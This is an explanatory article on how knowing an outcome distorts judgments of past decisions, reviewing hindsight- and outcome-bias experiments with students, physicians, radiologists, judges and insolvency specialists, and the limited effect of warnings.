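# Reducing the influence of outcome knowledge in incident review and peer review

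## What does knowing the outcome do to a judgment about the past, and when is that an error?

Incident review examines the decisions or events that preceded an accident, a bad clinical result or some other harm. In peer review, as hospitals and professional bodies use the term, colleagues in the same field assess a professional's work. In both, the reviewers usually know how the case ended before they judge what the people involved did. Psychologists have studied the effects of this knowledge since the 1970s. Knowing that a case ended badly tends to make the harm look more foreseeable and the earlier decision look worse. Researchers have tried to reduce these effects with measures ranging from simple warnings to case files that stop before the outcome. The same problem arises when the person under review had an AI system's output available when making the decision.

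Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to evaluate a physician's decision to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain from a heart condition. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have it die from it. Each student read a version in which the operation succeeded and a version in which the man died, scattered among thirteen other medical cases. The students rated the thinking behind each decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

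### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

The students' ratings are an example of outcome bias, which is rating the quality of a decision by how it turned out, even though the decision-maker had the same information either way. Hindsight bias is judging an event more likely or more foreseeable after learning that it happened than one would have beforehand. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) illustrates the difference with a risky operation that kills the patient. An observer with hindsight bias exaggerates how foreseeable the death was, while an observer with outcome bias thinks less of the decision to operate, or of the surgeon. Both terms assume a mistake. The neutral term "outcome effect" means the measured difference between judgments of the same decision given different outcomes, whether or not that difference is an error.

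The founding experiments on hindsight bias date from 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper in a journal on health care quality, describes the method. Participants read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage covered the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. It had four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. The foresight group read only the passage, without the outcome. Four hindsight groups read the same passage plus a last sentence presenting one of the endings as true, so three of the four groups read a false ending. All participants then assigned a probability to each ending in light of the passage.

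In one run of the experiment, the foresight group put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while people who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Similarly, the average for a Gurka victory was 21.3% in the foresight group and 38.4% among people who had read that the Gurkas won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six runs with four different events. In all 24, people who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than the foresight group did, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Reading that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds people gave it.

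The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Readers who believed the British had won rated this sentence's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 in the foresight group and 4.11 among readers who believed the Gurkas had won. The same influence can affect a reviewer's list of missed warning signs, since the reviewer compiles it after the event.

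People still showed this effect when Fischhoff asked them to disregard the ending. In a second experiment, 80 students answered as they would have if they had not known the ending, and they still gave the reported endings a probability 9.2 points higher. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending put its probability 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Neither figure was reliably smaller than the original 10.8 points.

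Baron and Hershey wanted an effect on the evaluation of decisions that did not run through probability at all. That is why the bypass story states the 8%. Nobody has to estimate the risk, so nobody can inflate it. Over all the matched pairs in their first experiment, the students gave the version with the good ending the higher rating in 44% of cases and the lower rating in 9%. Other experiments in the series closed off other explanations:

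- In simple gambles, where a fair roulette wheel settled the result, a man who turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 averaged 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even an outcome that he never experienced counted. When he took the $200, raters thought better of him if the gamble would have failed (15.1) than if it would have paid (9.3).
- In another experiment the physician who decided never carried out the procedure, so that a death could not reflect on anyone's surgical skill. The ratings still followed the outcome, and so did predictions of the physician's future competence.
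- In the last, students watched a fictional classmate draw from a "mystery" deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary one. A red card won $20. After a win on the mystery deck the sensible course was to stay with it, and after a loss to leave it. The classmate always switched, and so played better in the losing version. Yet 13 of the 29 students who saw two wins became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing; of the 29 who saw two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

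The experiment had only twenty students, and each of them saw both versions of every case. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom read only one version, and used a preregistered analysis plan. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. The gap was smaller when the patient had made the decision himself, with average ratings of 1.76 and 0.90.

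After their first experiment, Baron and Hershey questioned eight students, seven of whom said that outcomes should not count but still showed the effect. But in the replication, most people thought the outcome should count. Only 44 rated its importance below the middle of the scale. They also favoured the successful decision, but with so few people, the size of their bias is very uncertain. So for most of the replication sample, the effect did not violate a standard they held. Whether people endorse it on reflection is a separate question, which Kneer and Skoczen test in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*.

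Outcome bias may not work through hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey thought that in ordinary life it could, in addition to the direct effect they had isolated. A death would make the risk look obvious, and the obvious risk would make the decision look bad. Blank and colleagues tested for this in a survey of 282 people in Britain and Germany shortly after the 2012 Olympics. People who thought the Games were a success had a better opinion of the decision to award them to London, as did people who thought a good result was foreseeable, but there was no sign that either association depended on the other. The survey was correlational and concerned a positive event, so it is weak evidence about fatal accidents. Pezzo (2018) tested three possible intermediate steps for outcome bias and found that none explained most of it. Correcting a reviewer's sense of what was foreseeable may therefore leave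 their judgment of the decision unchanged.

### Components and causes

The review *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) distinguishes three components of hindsight bias. Memory distortion is a false recollection of one's own earlier judgment ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is a belief about the world ("It had to happen"), and foreseeability is a belief about one's own abilities ("I knew it would happen"). These components can move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their own expectations shifted toward the outcome, while their ratings of its foreseeability and inevitability fell once they had learned it. An outside reviewer who made no forecast has no earlier judgment to misremember, so the other two components matter most.

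Roese and Vohs trace the bias to several sources, including selective recall, in which new information strengthens the memories that fit it and leaves the rest dormant. As a result, a week after reading about a romantic encounter that ended in rape, people misremembered its earlier details in ways that matched the ending. Kreis, Pachur and Groß (2021), in *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*, found that this kind of updating does not require the correct answer. Their 292 participants estimated the populations of countries and showed the bias after receiving relevant information that did not include the correct figures.

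A second source of the bias is sense-making, the construction of a causal story. Before an event, people can see that many causes might lead to many results, but once they know the result, they focus on it and search for what led to it. The more coherent the story they construct, the larger the bias. People also mistake the ease with which they can now explain the outcome for a sign that it was likely all along. A surprising outcome increases the bias only if the person finds an explanation that removes the surprise. The link between coherence and bias is awkward for incident review, because reviewers have to produce a coherent causal account.

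Motives may also contribute, since people like to see the world as orderly and predictable and prefer not to be blamed when something goes wrong. But most of the evidence points to ordinary thinking as the larger influence. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) statistically pooled many studies in their meta-analysis, *The hindsight bias*, and found an asymmetry in the effect that suggested cognitive causes more than motivational ones.

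### How large the effect is

Researchers measure hindsight bias in two ways. In the memory design, a person makes an estimate before an event and tries to recall it afterwards. Fischhoff and a colleague used this design with President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. People later remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. The hypothetical design compares a foresight group with a separate hindsight group, which is told the outcome but answers as if it did not know. The hypothetical design is more useful for reviews of past decisions because reviewers seldom recorded a judgment before the outcome.

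To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often convert the gap to Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Suppose a foresight group puts the chance of a complication at 30% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the hindsight group averages 38%, *d* is 0.4.

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of .17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment, which they called small. With groups of equal size, that correlation corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a similar mean *d* of .39 (95% confidence interval .36 to .42). If the judgments follow a bell curve, a *d* of .39 puts the average person who knew the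 outcome above about 65% of those who didn't, so the two groups overlap heavily.

Neither average describes an incident review very well. Both teams found unusually large effects for general-knowledge questions, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones for real events and case histories. They also found that studies that aimed to reduce the bias did not, on the whole, report less of it. Outcome bias may be the bigger problem in practice. In the replication of the bypass case, *d* was 0.77 when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when the physician had. But both figures come from a single story, so they are not directly comparable with an average over 252 results.

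Newer work mostly supports the older estimates. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found the bias. In another of their studies, on forward-looking judgments, the mean effect was 0.40, according to *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* found a memory distortion of similar size, with 399 people misremembering their earlier confidence as closer to their actual performance (*d* = .36). But *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, the FORRT entry for the 1975 paper itself, lists two failed replications beside the successful one, and Seda and colleagues concluded from theirs in 2025 that the original experiment replicates poorly. The general phenomenon does not depend on those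 particular vignettes. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own retrospective, cites findings from a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings, and Roese and Vohs cite studies in medicine, auditing and law. The size of the effect in any one kind of case is much less certain than its existence.

### When the outcome is legitimate evidence

None of these measurements shows by itself that anyone reasoned badly, because outcomes carry information. Roese and Vohs describe a physician who missed a tumour on an early X-ray. A colleague, looking at a later image that shows the tumour plainly, testifies that the first physician should have seen it. The later image is a good guide to the patient's treatment now, but it is a mistake to use it to decide what the first physician ought to have known.

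Early researchers recognised that it is sometimes correct to revise a judgment after learning the outcome. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Four draws with replacement produce two balls of each colour, and a fifth draw produces a blue one. The estimated chance of drawing blue was 50% before the fifth draw and should be somewhat higher after it. They objected that in real life such revisions often do little more than make events less surprising.

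A reviewer can be in the same position as the person at the urn. Suppose a reviewer thinks a procedure's risk of harm was either 1% or 10%, and finds both equally plausible. The expected risk is then 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. The reviewer then learns that the patient was harmed. Harm is ten times as likely if the risk was 10%, so by Bayes' rule the probability that it was 10% rises from 50% to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.005), or about 91%. The expected risk rises to about 9.2%.

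| | Before the outcome | After harm | After no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the risk was 10% | 50% | 91% | 48% |
| Probability that the risk was 1% | 50% | 9% | 52% |
| Expected risk | 5.5% | 9.2% | 5.3% |

The arithmetic is sound, and a hospital that ignored it would discard information about its own procedures. After harm, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.7, close to the doubling that Fischhoff observed, so the size of a shift alone cannot show whether it was a mistake. As the last column shows, a good outcome barely changes the estimate, because it was likely under either figure. This kind of reasoning therefore supports praise for a decision that ended well even less than it supports blame for one that ended badly.

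Whether the 9.2% bears on the physician's decision depends on what the reviewer was unsure about. If nobody could have known at the time which figure was right, the best available estimate was 5.5%, whatever the outcome. The reviewer learns something about the procedure from the harm, but nothing new about what the physician could have known. If the physician had a document giving one of the figures and the reviewer has not seen it, the harm is evidence about which figure it gave. Baron and Hershey call facts known only to the decision-maker "actor information", and they accept that outcomes may properly influence a judge who lacks it. The better remedy is to find the document. Once the reviewer has read a figure of 1% there, the outcome provides no further evidence about what the physician had read.

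### Whether hindsight bias is irrational

The philosopher Brian Hedden has turned these concessions into a general defence. Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), defines the phenomenon as an inequality. Let *H* be the event, for example that a train derailed, and let *S* be the degree, between 0 and 1, to which the decision-maker's evidence supported *H*. A reviewer shows hindsight bias when the reviewer's expectation of *S* is higher given *H* than it was without that knowledge:

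E(*S* | *H*) > E(*S*)

Hedden gives two independent reasons why this is often rational. The first is that a reviewer rarely has all the evidence that the person being judged had. A long-serving railway employee, for example, has seen and heard things that no briefing contains. Evidence points toward truths more often than toward falsehoods, so the derailment is some reason to think that the employee's full evidence pointed toward one.

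The second reason applies even when the reviewer has all the evidence, because it is often hard to tell how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. Hedden imagines someone with raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer who cannot remember how to write one step of the formula. The formula gives an exposed person a 0.999 chance of the cancer if the step is written one way and a 0.001 chance if it is written the other. If an exposed person then develops the cancer, the first version was very probably right, so the outcome is evidence of what the data supported all along. Hedden disputes the objection that a perfect reasoner would never be in such doubt, and adds that even if it is true, the bias is still the right response for imperfect reasoners, which includes every reviewer.

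*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a blog post on the same side, applies the argument to one's own past opinions. It says that people who are unsure what they thought, and who trust their own judgment, should conclude from the event that they had probably half expected it. A reader objected that the probability a person assigned last month is fixed and later events cannot change it. But later events can still be evidence of what it was, just as ice on a pond is evidence of yesterday's temperature for someone who never checked the thermometer. The objection has force when a written estimate survives, because the person can then look up the probability instead of inferring it.

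Gerken (2024) replies directly to Hedden in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, restating Hedden's insights as two principles and arguing that psychologists often recognise them, use them in their explanations and design their studies around them. On that basis Gerken finds ample evidence for both biases. Older papers support Gerken's description of how psychologists work. Baron and Hershey set out the problem of actor information three decades before Hedden and designed their experiments to exclude it. Fischhoff, too, accepted that a judge who had already seen several identical wars could properly learn from one more.

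The reply works better for outcome bias than for hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey told participants that the risk was 8%, so the patient's death could not supply a missing fact or help with a hard calculation, although Baron and Hershey concede that some participants may not have believed what they read. The reply is weaker for Fischhoff's passages. Every participant had the same text, which rules out Hedden's first reason, but nobody can say how strongly 150 words about a colonial war support a British victory, as Fischhoff admitted. The hindsight groups did misjudge what uninformed students would say. But most of them had read a false ending, and a person can reason well from a false report and still reach the wrong answer.

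Hedden allows that people err when they revise their view of the evidence by more than the outcome warrants, or for irrelevant reasons such as a wish for closure. But if some revision is justified, Hedden suggests, then debiasing, meaning any attempt to bring judgments closer to those of people who lack the biasing information, may make those judgments worse. Wittlin makes a related point about the courts in *Hindsight Evidence*, that bad outcomes can be real evidence of bad decision-making. How much weight a reviewer should give the outcome depends largely on what else is in the file. A reviewer who has the consent form, the monitor readings and the complication rate that the surgeon relied on can learn very little about the decision from the patient's death. A reviewer with only a two-page summary has more reason to take the death into account, but even better reason to ask for the rest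 of the record.

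## How strongly does the outcome sway professional reviewers?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or members of the public. Professional reviewers know their field, have often faced the same kind of decision, and may have practice in judging colleagues. Researchers have tested them, mostly in medicine and sometimes in law, by giving them the same record with different outcomes.

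### Ratings of care

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge 21 cases in which a patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury under anaesthesia. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, identical except for a plausible injury of the opposite severity, and randomly divided the versions into two sets for different reviewers. The reviewers, who did not know the study's purpose, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, based on their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice.

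In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers rated the care significantly worse when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. In a summary of the study, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality described care with a severe outcome as about 30% more likely to be judged substandard. That wording is easy to misread because the original figures are percentage points, not a ratio.

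A 31-point fall in the share of reviewers who call care appropriate can mean a much larger rise in criticism than a 30% relative increase. Suppose that after a temporary injury 60% of reviewers call the care appropriate, 30% call it less than appropriate and 10% cannot judge. If the 60% fell by 31 points to 29%, and all the reviewers who changed their answer became critics, the share of critics would roughly double, from 30% to 61%. A 30% relative increase would raise it only to 39%. The actual rise in criticism may have been less than 31 points, since some reviewers could have moved to "impossible to judge".

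Every patient in those cases was injured, so the anaesthetists did not compare harm with a good outcome. Banham-Hall and Stevens made that comparison in a 2019 experiment with 93 British doctors, which the emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's describes and criticises in *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*. The doctors scored the care in three short cases from 1 to 5, as if for a hospital governance meeting. In each case they read, at random, either that the patient had recovered fully or that the patient had died shortly after discharge. For a patient with a swollen leg, doctors rated the same care as good after a recovery and poor after a death, and for a patient with a headache, the ratings were adequate and poor. The ending had no detectable effect in the third case, a patient with chest pain, but individual scores still ranged from very poor to excellent, so reviewers also disagreed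 for reasons other than the outcome. The sample was small and apparently came from one hospital.

In a larger American experiment, the effect of the outcome depended on the quality of care, which may explain why cases differ. Gupta and colleagues (2011), in *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments*, had 587 emergency physicians rate six cases written to range from poor to outstanding care. The outcome moved the rating by about one step when the care was middling, for example from average to good, and by less when the care was plainly good or bad. Good outcomes also raised ratings more than bad outcomes lowered them.

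Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, translated four of these cases for 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners. Each doctor read each case with a good ending, a bad ending or none. In the headache case, where the care was excellent, the ending made no difference. In the other three, it changed the share of doctors who considered the care adequate:

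| Case and intended quality of care | No ending | Good ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 84% | 88% | 44% |
| Trauma (below average) | 31% | 43% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 8% | 24% | 5% |

Most doctors already approved of the care in the abdominal pain case, so a good outcome could raise approval only a little, while a bad one lowered it by 40 points. In the chest pain case, hardly anyone approved to begin with, and the good outcome had the larger effect. The finding that good outcomes have more influence is therefore not a general rule, since it depends partly on how many doctors already approve of the care.

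Knowing the outcome also affected the doctors' estimates of risk in the abdominal pain case. They put the chance of a bad outcome at 15% when given no ending and 32% when given a bad one. In the headache case, the estimates stayed between 7% and 8% whatever the ending, and Plaum and colleagues suggest that the doctors all recognised the complication as rare. The symptom itself does not seem to explain the difference, since the British doctors showed the opposite pattern, with an effect for headache and none for chest pain.

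### Risk and negligence

In an experiment with 235 American psychiatrists, those who knew how two cases ended rated the risk at the time of release higher than those who did not, but they were not significantly more likely to say that the care fell below the professional standard. One case concerned a 34-year-old man who came to an emergency room with suicidal thoughts and went home with an appointment in seven days. The other concerned a 20-year-old inpatient who had arrived with homicidal thoughts and left after petitioning for release. About half of the psychiatrists read that the first patient shot himself two days later and that the second stabbed someone to death five days after leaving.

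That second result is only weakly reassuring. The question about the standard of care had a yes-or-no answer, and small shifts are harder to detect in such answers than in ratings from 1 to 7. Among psychiatrists who did not belong to the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, a professional body for forensic psychiatry, those who knew the endings found negligence more often than those who did not. The researchers calculated that they would have needed almost three times as many of these psychiatrists to confirm a difference of that size.

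Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that Oeberst and Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal case with or without its outcome. Judges who knew about the harm considered it more foreseeable and found negligence more often, and their higher ratings of foreseeability statistically accounted for the difference in verdicts. The survey about the London Olympics showed no sign of such a link. But criminal negligence requires that the defendant could have foreseen the harm, so anything that inflates ratings of foreseeability can directly affect the verdict. The wording of the question also mattered, as judges with and without the outcome gave similar answers when asked whether harm of some kind was foreseeable.

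Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, ran two much larger experiments involving 1,729 insolvency lawyers, accountants, trustees and other specialists in total, including some judges. All read about a new chief executive with a risky plan to rescue a failing company. In the first experiment, the case either stopped at the plan or also described the company's bankruptcy. On an 11-point scale where higher is worse, participants rated the plan 4.8 on average without the ending and 6.2 with it (*d* of about 0.66). The perceived chance of bankruptcy rose only from 48% to 52% (*d* = 0.20).

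In the second experiment, the researchers asked about three possible endings instead of one. The effect on foreseeability was larger, and the estimated chance of bankruptcy rose from 34% to 42% (*d* = 0.49). Knowing about the bankruptcy again worsened opinions of the plan, by about 0.65 standard deviations, and knowing about a successful rescue improved them by about 0.9. In both experiments, outcome knowledge changed the specialists' opinion of the decision more than their estimate of the risk.

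The results for legal responsibility were inconsistent. The chief executive's rating rose from 2.4 to 2.8 out of 7 in the first experiment and did not change in the second. But in the second experiment, the specialists who did not know the outcome read a full description of the bankruptcy, then rated how responsible the chief executive would be if it happened. Both groups therefore had the same bankruptcy in mind when they answered. For this reason, and because the questions differed between the experiments, the second result is poor evidence that these specialists can judge responsibility without regard to the outcome.

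### Reading the same evidence differently

Knowing that a case ended badly can also change how a reviewer reads the evidence used to judge it. During labour, obstetricians check a tracing of the baby's heart rate for signs that the baby is short of oxygen. In *Interpreting the fetal heart rate tracing* (1998), 36 obstetricians each reviewed two cases twice, a month apart, once with the newborn's real outcome and once with an invented opposite outcome. When told the outcome was poor, they were more likely to find evidence of oxygen shortage in the same tracing and to call the decision about delivery incorrect.

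In *Does knowledge of fetal outcome influence the interpretation of intrapartum cardiotocography*, Reif, Schott and colleagues (2016) tested how much knowing the outcome changed professionals' readings of fetal heart-rate tracings at seven European university hospitals. 123 professionals read 42 tracings without knowing how the babies had fared. Two months later, 93 of them read the tracings again, this time knowing the acidity of each newborn's blood, which rises when oxygen runs short. For the babies with the most acidic blood, the share of readings classed as pathological rose from 44.7% to 67.5%, and recommendations to correct the cause quickly or deliver immediately rose from 42.1% to 71.7%. For the healthiest group, pathological readings fell from 23.4% to 14.1%. If the readers had simply become stricter over the two months, pathological readings would not have fallen for this group.

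The blood results were real, so some of the revised readings may have described the babies' condition more accurately. But the revised readings are still a poor guide to what a doctor could have read from the tracing during labour. In the 1998 experiment, the obstetricians changed their readings even though the outcomes were invented and gave no information about the babies' condition.

The outcome also sways reviewers who are looking for errors of reasoning. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2016), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, gave 37 physicians eight cases and a list of cognitive biases, and asked which biases had affected the doctor in each case. The physicians identified an average of 1.75 biases per case when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one. Their agreement on which biases were present never exceeded 0.044, on a scale where 0 is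 chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reviewer who attributes a wrong diagnosis to the doctor's bias may therefore be influenced by knowing the outcome.

Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave focus groups of British doctors one of three endings to a psychiatric case halfway through their discussion. In the preliminary results, the doctors kept to the management plans they had already favoured, but those who learned of a homicide pointed to passages about danger to others that they had previously passed over, and those who learned that nothing bad had happened viewed the original plan much more favourably.

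### What radiologists see

Radiology has a perceptual form of the problem called visual hindsight bias, in which an abnormality is easier to see when the viewer knows it is there. An expert witness in a dispute over a missed tumour looks at the earlier X-ray knowing that there is something to find and roughly where. Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that an abnormality can become so obvious once someone points it out that even jurors see it. Jurors are then hard to persuade that a trained radiologist could reasonably have missed it.

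In *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making*, Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms put twelve board-certified radiologists in the position of the original reader and then of an expert witness. The radiologists first read 40 chest images, half of which contained nodules, knowing only that the patients had coughed for more than three weeks. Two weeks later they read the same images again without realising it. This time, like an expert witness, they were told that the images had been reported as normal, that every patient had a tumour six months later, and which lobe of the lung it was in.

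On average, the radiologists correctly located 35% of the nodules in the first reading and 45% in the second. Nearly all of the gain came from nodules that were hard to see. The average reader found 0.9 of the five faintest nodules at first and 2.1 with the extra information, while the figure for the seven most obvious went only from 5.1 to 5.2. The story about later tumours was false for the 20 normal images, and the average number of false findings in the named lobe of those images rose from 4.2 to 7.8. Wrong marks elsewhere in the lungs became much rarer. The information had directed the radiologists' search, and they found both real and imaginary nodules where they looked. No comparison group read the images twice without the information, so practice may explain part of the gain.

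An expert's honest statement that "the tumour is visible on the first image" is weak evidence that a careful colleague should have reported it. *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists* (Schill, Gray and Brady, 2023) cites research on cases that two or three physicians had at first considered normal. In 82% of these cases, tumours were "visible in retrospect", up to 53 months before diagnosis. *Blinded Radiologists, Expert Witnesses Differ in Conclusions* (HealthDay) reports that 31 radiologists who read a disputed scan without knowing about the lawsuit did not confirm the expert witnesses' conclusions.

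Schill and colleagues wanted to know whether the change was in perception or only in the willingness to report an abnormality. They showed radiologists mammograms with varying amounts of visual noise, each containing either a mass or a calcification. The abstract reports 40 readers, but the methods and statistical tests refer to 34. Readers saw the clear versions first in some blocks of images and the noisiest first in others. Six different mammograms appeared in random order at each noise level so that readers could not carry an answer over from one image to the next. After each image, they rated their confidence that it showed a mass or a calcification.

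The experiment measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which here is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen calcification as more like a calcification than a randomly chosen mass. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the noisiest images, accuracy was 0.60 when readers had seen the clear versions earlier and 0.55 when they had not. The benefit was small and confined to poor images, and there was no difference overall. The experiment shows that prior knowledge helps radiologists classify a faint abnormality, but because every mammogram was abnormal, it did not test whether they would notice one on an image that might be normal.

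### Does experience protect reviewers?

The size of the effect did not vary with seniority among the British doctors or with years of experience among the Dutch ones. In Chen, Littlefair and colleagues' *The effect of visual hindsight bias on radiologist perception* (2020), sixteen radiologists sharpened blurred chest images until they could see a nodule, then blurred the images until it disappeared. Knowing where the nodule was affected how much blur they could tolerate, especially when the nodule was faint, but experienced and less experienced readers did not differ significantly.

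*Hindsight bias: an impediment to accurate probability estimation in clinicopathologic conferences* (Dawson, Arkes and colleagues, 1988) reports an experiment with 160 physicians and trainees at four such conferences, where doctors work through a real case before learning the confirmed diagnosis. Half estimated the probabilities of five possible diagnoses before the announcement. The other half heard the diagnosis first, then gave the estimates they thought they would have made beforehand. Of those who did not know the correct diagnosis, 30% rated it the most probable, compared with 50% of those who did. Less experienced doctors showed hindsight bias consistently, whereas the more experienced showed it only on the easier cases.

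The forensic psychiatrists are another possible exception, since members of the academy showed no significant shift in their risk ratings. But they also gave higher ratings than other psychiatrists when they did not know the outcome, so they may already have been more cautious about such patients. Regular practice in reviewing is not a dependable protection, because the insolvency specialists were swayed even though more than 80% of them investigated or decided liability as part of their work. The evidence on judges is also mixed. Strohmaier and colleagues cite one experiment in which judges ignored what a police search had found when deciding whether it was justified, and another in which judges were affected, but less than mock jurors.

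Pooled results are mixed on whether expertise reduces hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a smaller bias among people familiar with the task, but Guilbault and colleagues later found no difference between experts and others. Schill and colleagues cite work in which people who knew more about baseball showed more hindsight bias about it. Expertise could plausibly reduce the bias, because experts have a better sense of how often things go wrong, or increase it, because they can more easily explain why things went wrong.

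The problem doesn't seem to be limited to a few unsuitable reviewers whom a hospital could replace. Gupta and colleagues looked for individuals who were especially prone to the effect and found no evidence that it was concentrated in them. Among the insolvency specialists, the bankruptcy lowered opinions of the plan almost twice as much in those who believed strongly in free will as in those who believed in it weakly. Strohmaier and colleagues interpret this to mean that a wish to blame contributes to the effect, partly because the difference disappeared when the company survived. The specialists with weaker beliefs still showed a clear effect.

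### Short cases and real files

These experiments isolate the effect of the outcome well, but they are much simpler than a real review. The psychiatric cases ran to fewer than 750 words each and the first bankruptcy case to about 400. The reviewers worked alone, could not question anyone involved and knew that their ratings would not end a career. A full file might weaken the effect, because records of what the staff knew leave reviewers less to infer from the outcome. It might also strengthen the effect, because a longer file contains more remarks and readings that look like warnings to someone who knows the outcome. The fetal tracings and chest images were closer to the material that professionals use, and knowing the outcome still changed how they read it.

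In practice, a hospital is more likely to investigate a death than a recovery after the same care, so its reviewers seldom see cases that ended well. In the Dutch trauma case, 31% of doctors approved of the care when they weren't told the outcome, and 43% approved when told the patient did well. A lucky result can therefore raise approval of care that most doctors consider inadequate, and a review system that starts from bad outcomes will usually not examine that care at all.

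## Does it help to warn reviewers or tell them to ignore the outcome?

A hospital could add a caution about hindsight to its reviewers' instructions at almost no cost. Psychologists tested this kind of remedy soon after describing the bias. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, a technical report that preceded a 1977 journal article, Fischhoff (1976) gave 109 paid volunteers 27 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers and the correct one circled. The volunteers stated the probability they would have assigned to one of the answers if they had not known which was right.

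One group received only those directions. A second group was also told that its responses were extremely important and deserved as much attention as possible. A third read a description of the bias, with an example in which knowing the answer had raised people's estimates from 50% to 60%. Fischhoff asked this group to do everything it could to avoid the bias, to recall any reasons for believing the wrong answer, and not to overcorrect.

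Neither the appeal for effort nor the description of the bias helped. People who had not seen the answers gave the correct ones an average probability of 52.6%. Among those who had seen them, the average was 62.2% with no extra instruction, 61.8% with the appeal and 63.1% with the description. The volunteers joined groups according to the session times they preferred, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but such differences are unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

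Later papers differ in how they describe another early test, by Wood in 1978. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, cite it as evidence that alerting people to the bias does not reduce it. Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988), in *Hindsight bias: An interaction of automatic and motivational factors?*, say that Wood compared two instructions, to answer as one had before or to answer as other students would, and that the choice of instruction made no difference to the bias.

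Hell and colleagues tested whether prize money would reduce hindsight bias. In their experiment, 59 biology students estimated quantities such as the length of a hundred-mark note and tried to recall their estimates a week later. They saw the correct answers either straight after estimating or just before the recall test. In the final booklet, 28 of the students read that they would receive an extra 25 marks if they were among the three most accurate, on top of the 18 marks that everyone received. The prize did not significantly reduce the bias overall, though it did remove the extra bias that appeared when students saw the answers just before recall. Unlike these students, outside reviewers usually have no earlier estimates to recall.

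Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, concludes that warnings have "no discernible effect" on the bias and that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it more.

### Why people cannot correct their own judgments

Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, cite Wilson and Brekke's 1994 conditions for self-correction. People must want to correct the bias, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust their judgment accordingly. A warning can give reviewers a reason to correct the bias and information about its direction, but they can't learn from it how much a given outcome has shifted a given judgment.

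The reviewer cannot tell how large the shift is either. According to Fischhoff, as soon as people hear an answer, they fit it into what they already know about the topic, so naturally that they do not notice. Afterwards, the evidence seems always to have pointed to that answer. In an earlier experiment in the same report, people who did not know Aladdin's nationality gave the correct answer, Chinese, an average probability of 13%. People who had just learned it thought they would have given it 32%.

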